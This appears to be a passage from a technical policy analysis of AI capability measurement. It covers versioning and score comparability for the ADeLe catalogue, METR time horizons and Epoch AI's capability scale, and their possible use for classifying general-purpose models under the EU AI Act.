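The researchers who built ADeLe control its releases. On their website, they invite others to get in touch about annotating new benchmarks or adding levels or dimensions, but the site has no rules for accepting proposals. Researchers who maintain their own catalogue know its design well and can act quickly, but they can also move on to other projects and may have a stake in the results. Microsoft Research is one of the three institutions behind ADeLe, and Microsoft sells AI products.

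The Council of Europe relied on a small group of authors, then consulted widely and published a provisional edition in 2018, two years before the final one. This gave teachers and exam boards time to object and prepare. But 19 years passed between the original framework and the final Companion Volume, and even the OECD's much shorter timetable has slipped.

Open contribution is faster, and it works better for some parts of a catalogue than for others. The OECD lets researchers submit benchmarks and other evaluations to an online repository, and it decides with its experts which ones are suitable for future updates. Researchers can therefore contribute evidence while the OECD keeps control of the scales. The OECD also planned to survey experts monthly about capabilities that public benchmarks don't cover, which could keep the ratings current between editions. If anyone could add a dimension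 directly, the catalogue would probably fill up with overlapping entries, such as three versions of planning.

The numbering rule suggests a way to divide the work. A maintainer could issue corrections alone. Anyone could publish an experimental dimension under a temporary code, and the maintainer could admit it once it had passed the checks for new rubrics. Breaking changes would go to a committee that includes outsiders, with a few months' notice and no more than one such release a year. (A catalogue that a law refers to would need stricter rules.)

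The committee should decide on each breaking change before it sees how the change would affect particular companies' models. Otherwise, a member may favour a new annotator because it would raise their employer's model from 4.9 to 5.2.

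## Keeping scores comparable across versions

When a catalogue goes from version 1 to version 2, the scores that people have already published stay on the old scale. Someone will put an old 4.0 next to a new 3.6 and conclude that the newer system is weaker. A maintainer has four main ways to deal with this, listed here from the strongest to the weakest:

| Option | What it requires | Main problem |
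|---|---|---|
| Run the old systems again | The same models, tools and scaffolds | Providers withdraw models, and the software around them changes |
| Recompute scores from stored results | Each system's result on every item | The archive has nothing for new or reworded items |
| Link the two scales | Items or systems with scores under both versions | The conversion is an estimate that rests on assumptions |
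| Break the series | Nothing | Readers lose the trend |

Rerunning models gives the cleanest comparison but is often impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model has an even chance of completing. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, it made new estimates for only 14 of 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some (such as GPT-2 and GPT-3) needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

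Models with downloadable weights are safer for comparing versions, because anyone can keep a copy and run it on new items. Nine of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues profiled with ADeLe have downloadable weights. The other six belong to OpenAI, which can withdraw them, so it would make sense to run those six on draft items for the next version while they are still available.

A smaller battery takes less work to rerun. ADeLe-Light thins out items with nearly the same demand profile, keeping 6,179 of ADeLe's 16,108, and gives ability profiles similar to those from the full battery. But two items that look redundant on the existing dimensions may differ on a new one, so anyone who adds a dimension would have to select the items again.

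Stored results are as good as reruns if a revision changes only the levels, the dimensions or the curve fitting, because none of these affects how a system answered. The archive has to contain the result for each item, because nobody can break down a benchmark average of 71% by level.

If no other method works, the maintainer should break the series and show old and new scores in separate charts. The maintainer should also do this when the meaning of a dimension has changed, as with the CEFR's new pronunciation scale.

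### Linking with bridge items

Suppose that the old models are gone and only their ability scores survive. The old test items still exist, so annotators can rate some of them under both rubrics. These are the bridge items. In this example, the new levels are averages over several annotators, which is why they aren't whole numbers:

| Bridge item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
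| New level | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

One old level is worth 0.8 of a new level, and the line through the five points is

new = 0.8 × old + 0.2

A system with an old ability of 4.0 therefore has a new ability of 3.4. The system is no weaker, because it still solves about half of the items like D, but those items now have a lower level. A newer system that scores 3.6 would have scored (3.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 4.25 on the old scale, so it is the stronger of the two. The success curve also gets steeper, with k rising from 1 to 1.25, because the same drop in success now happens over fewer levels.

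Real bridge items scatter around the line, which makes the slope from ordinary regression too flat. If the levels had the same averages and spreads as above but a correlation of only 0.9, the slope would fall to 0.72, and the old 4.0 would become 3.32. Regressing in the opposite direction would then convert 3.32 to 3.81 instead of 4.0. One standard solution in educational testing is to use the ratio of the two standard deviations as the slope. This gives 0.8, and converting a score back returns the original value.

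Five bridge items are also too few to fit the conversion line precisely. If items typically fall 0.3 levels from the line, converting an old score of 4.0 has a standard error of about 0.16 levels with five items and 0.04 with a hundred. For an old score of 7, which is above all the bridge items, the standard error rises to 0.40 with five and 0.09 with a hundred, assuming the line stays straight. ADeLe's rubrics stop at 5+, so its highest ability scores are the hardest to convert.

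The conversion is valid only if the levels are equally spaced, both versions measure the same underlying ability, and the bridge items are representative of the battery.

Equal intervals on METR's scale don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. The scale is logarithmic, so going from 3 to 30 minutes counts as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so the first of those jumps is much easier than the second. If one version of a catalogue has a flat stretch like this and the other doesn't, a straight-line conversion between them will be wrong in that range. Plotting the bridge items should reveal the bend, and a curve can then replace the line.

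A change in what a rubric measures is harder to spot. If a revised logic rubric starts to include induction, bridge items that require only deduction may still fit the line perfectly. The best check is to take a few systems that can run on both versions, convert their old scores and see whether the conversion errors depend on the type of system.

The items that link versions should be representative, because a link based entirely on medical questions may not hold for law or geometry. In a note on the limits of its metric, METR (2026) acknowledges that the pool it draws tasks from isn't well defined, so reasonable ways of extending the task set could give quite different trends. For instance, all its tasks were self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

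### When levels only have an order

A maintainer may be confident that level 4 is harder than level 3, but not that the step between them is as large as the step from 2 to 3. In that case, averaging levels or fitting straight lines to them is not justified. Zhou and colleagues intend their levels to form a ratio scale, but their Nature supplement also cites researchers who argue that any order-preserving transformation of a fitted ability scale gives an equally valid model.

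One solution is to match percentiles. Suppose that 30% of 200 bridge items are at old level 4 or above. Under the new rubric, 42% are at level 3 or above and 18% are at level 4 or above. An old cutoff of 4 therefore falls somewhere between 3 and 4 on the new scale. Interpolating to 3.5 would assume the equal steps that the maintainer doesn't trust, so it is better to report the range. (A legal threshold can't be a range, which is a problem for whoever drafts the law.)

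*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, used percentiles to convert a cutoff from one scale to two others. The cutoff was a 12-point gap on Epoch AI's capability index. At the same percentile of the audited papers, the gap was 94.7 points on a chess-style Elo rating and 5.0 points on an index by Artificial Analysis. The converted cutoffs depend on which papers are included, and the Artificial Analysis index was available for only 55% of the audited papers.

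Two scales can also agree closely on order and still be poor substitutes for each other in individual cases. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* compares Epoch's index with another capability measure for 118 model versions. As *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports, the correlation is 0.95, and 0.97 for ranks. Predicting one measure from the other would still typically miss by

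√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31

standard deviations. The best models improved by about 1.2 standard deviations a year, so the typical error is worth about three months of progress. That hardly matters for a ten-year trend, but it could easily reverse the order of two models released in the same season.

A maintainer who has stored results can use a simpler method that relies only on the order of the levels. For each system, they can report the highest level at which it solves at least half of the items, then recompute this with the new levels.

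### How a new dimension changes old scores

When ADeLe scores a system on one dimension, its dominance rule drops items that have a higher demand on another dimension. Adding a new dimension such as error recovery can therefore change a system's logic score, and the change can differ between systems that previously had the same score.

Suppose that 100 items count toward level 3 of logical reasoning, and a system solves 60 of them. The maintainer then adds a dimension, and 40 of the items turn out to have level 4 or above on it, so they no longer count toward the logic curve. The system had solved only 10 of those 40, so its success rate rises to 50 out of 60, or 83%. On a curve with steepness k = 1, this change at level 3 raises the system's implied ability from 3.4 to 4.6.

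A second system might also have solved 60 of the 100 items, but with 30 of its successes among the excluded items. Its success rate falls to 30 of 60, which implies an ability of 3.0. Both systems started with a 3.4 for logic and end up 1.6 levels apart. No linking formula can convert the old scores to the new ones, because the same old score would have to become two different new scores.

Curve fitting adds a smaller effect. Levels with at least 100 items have equal weight in ADeLe's fit, and levels with fewer have proportionally less. If level 3 had only 60 items left, it would have 60% of its former weight in fitting the logic curve.

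Extending a scale can cause the same problem. An item at 5+ for both logic and natural sciences currently counts toward both curves. If a revision splits 5+ and the item turns out to be at level 5 for logic and level 7 for natural sciences, it would no longer count toward the logic curve. Zhou and colleagues expect to make both kinds of change.

The simplest remedy is to keep the old slice by leaving the new dimension out of the rule for the old dimensions. Scores then stay comparable across versions, but the flaw that the new dimension exposed remains. Failures that may have had little to do with logic still lower the first system's logic score.

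If the results for each item are available, the maintainer can apply the new slice to old systems by annotating the items with the new rubric, without running any model. It seems best to publish both sets of scores, labelled, for one release and then make the new slice the standard. Systems for which only the final scores survive would keep their old-slice scores, which are comparable only with other old-slice scores.

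### Replacing the annotator

Every catalogue that relies on a language model to rate items will eventually have to replace that model. GPT-4o's ratings for ADeLe will remain usable after the model is retired, but new items will need another annotator, so the battery will contain levels from two sources. If the new annotator tends to rate items half a level lower than GPT-4o would, the new items will look easier than they are, and a system that fails them will look weaker than it is.

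ADeLe's annotator swap provides only limited evidence that scores stay comparable when the annotator changes. Predictions hardly changed when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o, but the researchers had retrained the predictors on the new levels. If DeepSeek-V3 had rated every item exactly one level higher, the retrained predictors would have done just as well, while every ability score would have risen by about one level. The agreement statistic, an r_WG of 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3, can't rule this out, because a one-level difference on every item would give the same value. Such a uniform shift is unlikely, but measuring the actual shift requires the average signed difference between the annotators' levels.

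A maintainer should have the old and new annotators rate the same items while both are available. If the differences between their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 levels, 400 items per rubric are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.07 levels (two standard errors). The maintainer should also check the shift separately at each level, since a new model may rate easy items the same and hard ones more strictly. The old annotator should rate a sample twice to show how much ratings vary without a change of annotator.

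If the old model is no longer available, the human consensus ratings can link the old scores to the new ones. ADeLe has 50 of these ratings per rubric, enough to measure the average shift to within about 0.2 levels. More would be useful, because human ratings remain usable after a company retires a model.

For a complete replacement, the cleanest solution is to have the new annotator rate the entire battery, then recompute every profile from stored results. Comparing the old and new scores of the same systems will show how far the scale has moved.

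### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. The first task set (TH1) had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 to make the 228-task Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

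Seven models have published horizons under both versions, given here in minutes:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Weak models went down and strong models went up, so no single factor converts one version to the other. But these seven models can act as a bridge in the same way as items. A straight line on logarithmic scales, with the ratio of standard deviations as its slope, gives

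new ≈ 0.332 × old^1.271

in minutes. METR didn't re-estimate Claude Opus 4.1, which had a TH1 horizon of 114 minutes, and the formula converts this to 137. As a test, a line fitted without GPT-5 predicts 164 minutes for GPT-5, well below the measured 214. The exponent also depends heavily on the two old GPT-4 models. Without them it falls to 1.06, though the estimate for Opus 4.1 hardly changes (140 minutes). The link is usable in the middle of the range and unreliable at the ends.

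METR had also changed the software that runs its tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
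| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for Claude and, on the new tasks, for o3. It fits the GPT-4o results less well, since most of that model's drop occurred on unchanged tasks. Other revisers would benefit from copying this design, because without it they couldn't tell whether scores changed because of the test or the scaffold.

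The move from TH1 to TH1.1 also changed the trend. For models since 2023, the time it takes the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had no TH1.1 scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their TH1 scores unconverted. If those models' horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the doubling time would have been shorter.

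A correction in March 2026 changed the scores again, without any new tests. METR (2026) explains that its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep success curves. This made the curves too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR could recompute the horizons because it had the results of each run. Its page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the correction with a date but still calls the version 1.1, so a TH1.1 score from February is not comparable with one from April. Under the numbering rule for catalogues, the correction would have raised the first number of the version.

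Changing the analysis seems to affect trends less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The move to TH1.1 changed the doubling time since 2023 by more than 10%, so a trend that holds under a different statistical analysis may still depend on the choice of tasks.

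METR (2026) reported in February that models had already nearly saturated TH1.1, and in May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some of these require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Such tasks are a good addition, but combining them with the old ones in a single score would change what the score measures.

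Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 110 days. That is faster than the 131-day doubling time under the older TH1.1 scale for models since 2023, but slower than the 89 days for models since 2024. TH1.1 can't reliably measure week-long horizons, because none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

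### Epoch AI's common scale

Epoch AI faces a harder version of the problem because it combines benchmarks that share no items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores that cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Models that have taken more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. If one model has taken an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has taken the medium one and a hard one, their results on the medium benchmark connect all three. To ensure enough overlap, the researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

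They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is again the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% and 88%. On WinoGrande, an easier test of common sense with D = 0 and α = 1, it predicts 83% and 93%.

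Ho and colleagues fix WinoGrande's values at round numbers by convention, so that results from different fits are easier to compare. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α. Epoch's public index uses the same method but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Anyone who converts between the two scales needs to know which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. In the paper, the June 2024 release has a capability of 1.81 and the October release 1.97. If nothing else changed, GPT-4 would score 125 on the index with the June release as the anchor and 119 with the October release.

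Epoch estimates all the models and benchmarks together, so new data can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. ADeLe's ability scores don't have this problem. The choice of benchmarks also affects Epoch's scores, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet. Later results may correct this, so it would help to publish the date of the fit with each score.

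The single scale is probably the biggest obstacle to using the method for a catalogue, which would need a separate link for each dimension. A conversion from Epoch's scale to METR's shows what one number can miss. Using METR's original data, Ho and colleagues estimated that

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

in minutes, with an R² of 0.85 (the formula explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon). For five of the models, it gives these results:

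| Model | Capability | Converted horizon | TH1 horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

The formula gets the general trend right but gives Claude Opus 4 only half its measured horizon. METR's tasks involve a lot of coding, which Claude models tend to do better than their general capability predicts, so the formula will tend to underestimate their horizons. Small errors in capability also cause large errors in the horizon, because a difference of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by 45%.

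*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap could also arise because METR's tasks were self-contained and had clear success criteria, while the companies' work is messier. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so dividing by 33 wouldn't give a reliable conversion for the next model.

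## Classifying general-purpose models under the EU AI Act

Small errors in a capability score matter more when the score determines whether a company has legal duties. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has rules for general-purpose models. Which rules apply depends on whether a model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The European Commission, the EU's executive, currently judges both mainly by the amount of computation used to train the model.

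In 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a collection of external studies on these rules. Three of the studies propose measuring what models can do, and two of those rely on ADeLe. The proposals are not Commission policy, and they leave the choice of legal thresholds to the regulator.

### What the law uses now

Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

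The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Exceptions are possible both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

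The second question depends on whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if appropriate tools, including benchmarks, show that it has such capabilities. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

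When designating a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the input and output modalities. Artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the rest as benchmarks and evaluations (including the model's autonomy and tools), its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end-users.

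| | General-purpose | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or an equivalent impact |
| Compute criterion | Over 10^23 operations, plus certain outputs | Over 10^25 operations |
| Exceptions | Models can qualify below the line or fail to qualify above it | The provider can contest the classification; the Commission can designate models below the line |
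| Main duties | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Also risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

Only the second test depends on how capable other models are. A model that performs many tasks competently in 2025 will still do so in 2027, but it may no longer be close to the most advanced models.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the changes include later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers. The Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendments and keeps the 10^25 presumption. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models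 would soon pass the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold but had not committed to doing so.

The classification now has financial consequences. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, took effect on 2 August 2026.

### From 14 abilities to four domains

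Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the first question. Several of them also helped to build ADeLe. They begin with the same 14 abilities that ADeLe drew on, then cut them to four domains to reduce the burden of testing:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

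They consider these the minimum for a general-purpose model, but accept that another selection could be defensible. They leave out ten abilities, including planning, memory, metacognition and mind modelling, as well as ADeLe's five knowledge dimensions.

An evaluator first decides what to test, including any tools, and excludes models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on the ADeLe battery, finds its ability in each domain, and combines the results into a verdict. Burden and colleagues consider two ways of combining them. One compares the average score with a threshold. The other counts the domains that pass a threshold, and might require three out of four.

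### What the sensitivity tests found

Burden and colleagues tried three averages on the 15 models from the original ADeLe study. The arithmetic mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, the harmonic mean penalises weaknesses heavily, and the geometric mean lies between the two. Here are the results for ten of the models:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
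|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.64 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.58 | Yes | No | No |
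| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.81 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.56 | No | No | No |

Eight of the 15 models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues tried 17 thresholds between 1 and 5, and according to their table of averages, the choice among the three means does not change any model's result at any of them.

The averages agree because these models have fairly even profiles. For example, domain scores of 4.2, 5.0, 5.6 and 6.5 would reproduce o1's averages:

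arithmetic mean = (4.2 + 5.0 + 5.6 + 6.5) / 4 ≈ 5.33

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/4.2 + 1/5.0 + 1/5.6 + 1/6.5) ≈ 5.19

If the lowest score is 1.0 instead of 4.2, the arithmetic mean falls to 4.53 and the harmonic mean to 2.61. At a threshold of 4.0, the model is general-purpose by the arithmetic mean but not by the harmonic mean. It would also qualify if only three of the four domains had to pass, but not if all four did.

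Burden and colleagues lean towards the arithmetic mean because it is simple and gives almost the same results. But one very high score can offset several low ones. A model with scores of 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 6.0 averages 4.13 and passes a threshold of 4.0, although three of its four domains fall below it. The 6.0 is also the least reliable of these scores, because ADeLe has to extrapolate above its hardest items. If each domain were scored pass or fail, a 6.0 would count no more than a 4.1, which seems safer for legal purposes.

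A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a domain. ADeLe splits language into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative, so the four domains contain six scores. The study's suggested pass-fail rule is three out of four, but its charts of the rule show counts up to six. Averaging the six scores with equal weight would make language and reasoning together two-thirds of the result instead of half.

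### A threshold of 4.0 would shrink the category

Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well, and they mention GPT-4o as a model it captures. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, so it would fall below the threshold.

Llama-3.1-405B is a more striking case. The study estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta has said that it trained this model on over 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

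6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

Under current rules, the model is therefore presumed to have systemic risk. At a threshold of 4.0, it wouldn't be classified as general-purpose, so the systemic-risk rules would no longer apply to it.

The Commission's criterion for general-purpose models is meant to correspond to roughly a billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about that size, averages 1.61 on ADeLe, so a threshold that kept the present boundary would probably have to be much closer to 1.6 than to 4. A regulator may want a narrower category, but adopting one would change the policy as well as the measurement.

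Measuring capabilities still has a clear advantage over counting operations or parameters. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores higher than Llama-3.1-405B, which is 29 times larger. (The study's chart of ability against compute is less useful. Its axis ends near 10^22 operations, so it appears to understate the compute of the largest Llama model by a factor of several hundred or more.)

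The classification also depends on the annotator. If a new annotator rated every item half a level higher, about eight models would pass at 4.0 instead of four, without any change in the models.

Under Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, thresholds and tools for assessing high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Burden and colleagues report that ADeLe routinely reached an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. That is somewhat generous, since the average over the 15 models was slightly below 0.85 on familiar tasks and about 0.1 below it on new benchmarks. These figures also measure how well ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, which is some evidence about the model's capabilities but very little about systemic risk.

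### Comparing models with people

The scores above are raw ADeLe levels. Burden and colleagues would prefer to adjust the levels to human results, so that a level means the same in every domain. They illustrate this adjustment with human results on six tasks from an earlier study, but they didn't apply it to the scores used in the threshold tests.

They propose recruiting people online to answer hundreds of items per domain, and say that dozens of answers per item are enough for tasks that one person in ten or one in a hundred can do. Dozens are too few for single items at the harder end. If one person in a hundred can solve an item, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 people will (0.99^50). A hundred such items would produce about 50 correct answers, which is enough to check the level as a whole but not to place each item.

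For the highest levels, they suggest extrapolating from easier items, using language models to pick out the hardest ones, and recruiting experts. All of these help, but recruiting experts requires care. If one person in a thousand can solve a physics problem, but one physicist in ten can, the problem is at level 3 relative to the population and level 1 relative to physicists. A law that cites a level would have to specify the reference group.

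It would also have to specify the formula for converting levels into proportions of people. Burden and colleagues equate level l with one person in 10^l, while the rule of thumb in the ADeLe preprint is one in 10^(l−1). A threshold of 4.0 therefore refers to tasks that one person in 10,000 can do under the first formula, or one in 1,000 under the second. Elsewhere, the study gives "a human-normed score of 50%" as an example of a threshold. If that means tasks that half of people can do, it corresponds to level 0.3 under the first formula, and all 15 models would pass, including one that averages 0.57.

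### Modalities and tools

Burden and colleagues would test each model in the modalities its developer built it for, so a text model would get written reasoning problems and a speech model spoken ones. If a model handles several modalities, its best result in each domain counts. This suits the legal question of whether a model is general-purpose, because misreading charts doesn't make a model that reasons well in text any less general. It would be a poor rule for an ability profile, because it hides differences between modalities that a profile should show.

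Image-generating models are harder to classify under the study's framework. Under the Commission's guidelines, a text-to-image model with enough training compute is normally general-purpose. To qualify under the study's framework, it would have to show abilities such as logical reasoning through pictures, which ADeLe's text-only battery does not test. A regulator would have to add new tests or keep a separate criterion for such models.

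The study also notes that interfaces, prompts and tools affect the result, and recommends that policymakers decide in advance which of these a model may use and give every model the same ones. Tools could easily decide a borderline case. GPT-4o's average is 0.10 short of 4.0, so if the average covers four domains, a gain of 0.4 levels in one of them would bring it to 4.0. A calculator might produce that gain on the reasoning items.

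### Do four domains suit agents?

Burden and colleagues note that a general-purpose model must also be able to act and pursue a goal. They don't add a domain for this, because they expect benchmarks to show whether a model can complete its tasks. But ADeLe's battery consists of questions with short, checkable answers, so a model can do well on it without having to plan a sequence of actions or recover when one fails.

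This may not matter much for the first legal question. Most agents run on language models that are good at the four domains, and in Song and colleagues' study, scores on non-agentic questions predicted agentic scores fairly well. The most likely mistake would involve a specialised model, such as one that can operate almost any computer program but writes poorly. It might do a wide range of tasks and still score low on comprehension and expression. A three-out-of-four rule would allow for one low score.

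Annex XIII lists autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, and the European Commission says in its FAQs for the AI Act Service Desk that they can be decisive. Two models with the same scores in the four domains could differ greatly in how long they can work without supervision. Planning and error recovery therefore seem to be the most important omissions for assessing systemic risk.

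The experts finished their work in June 2025, and the framework is meant to remain relevant for about two years, until around mid-2027. The lack of very hard items in ADeLe isn't a serious problem for the first question, because the boundary lies among much weaker models. But small models are improving, so more of them will pass a fixed threshold each year. Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold as models improve. That makes sense for classifying systemic risk, where models are compared with the most advanced ones, but less sense for defining a general-purpose model. If the threshold rose from 4.0 to 4.5, a model at 4.2 would lose its general-purpose status even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

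### When is a modified model new?

Developers keep changing their models after release, and other companies adapt them. The Commission currently treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, because a better boundary is hard to define. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

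Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing behaviour instead, as one possible factor in the decision. They would measure the original and the modified version in the same four domains and add up the absolute differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Suppose extra training in reasoning changes a model's scores from (4.0, 3.9, 3.6, 3.5) to (4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 4.9). The distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.4 = 2.0. If the threshold were 1.5, the further-trained model would count as a new model.

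Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, so ten updates of 0.2 each give a total distance of 2.0. This helps only if the regulator compares each update with the last version that counted as new. If the regulator compared it with the version just before it, the distance would be 0.2 every time and the model would never count as new.

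The threshold also has to allow for measurement error. If each ability score has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the distance between two sets of test results for an unchanged model will average about 0.45, because errors in either direction increase it.

The alternative they discuss is to compare individual answers. They describe a measure called CAPA, which corrects for chance:

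κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two versions that each get half of a set of four-option questions right would agree on a third of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.70. Their ability profiles could still be identical, because a profile depends on how many items a model gets right at each level, not on which ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models are supposed to do many things, and because agreement on answers depends more on the choice of benchmark.

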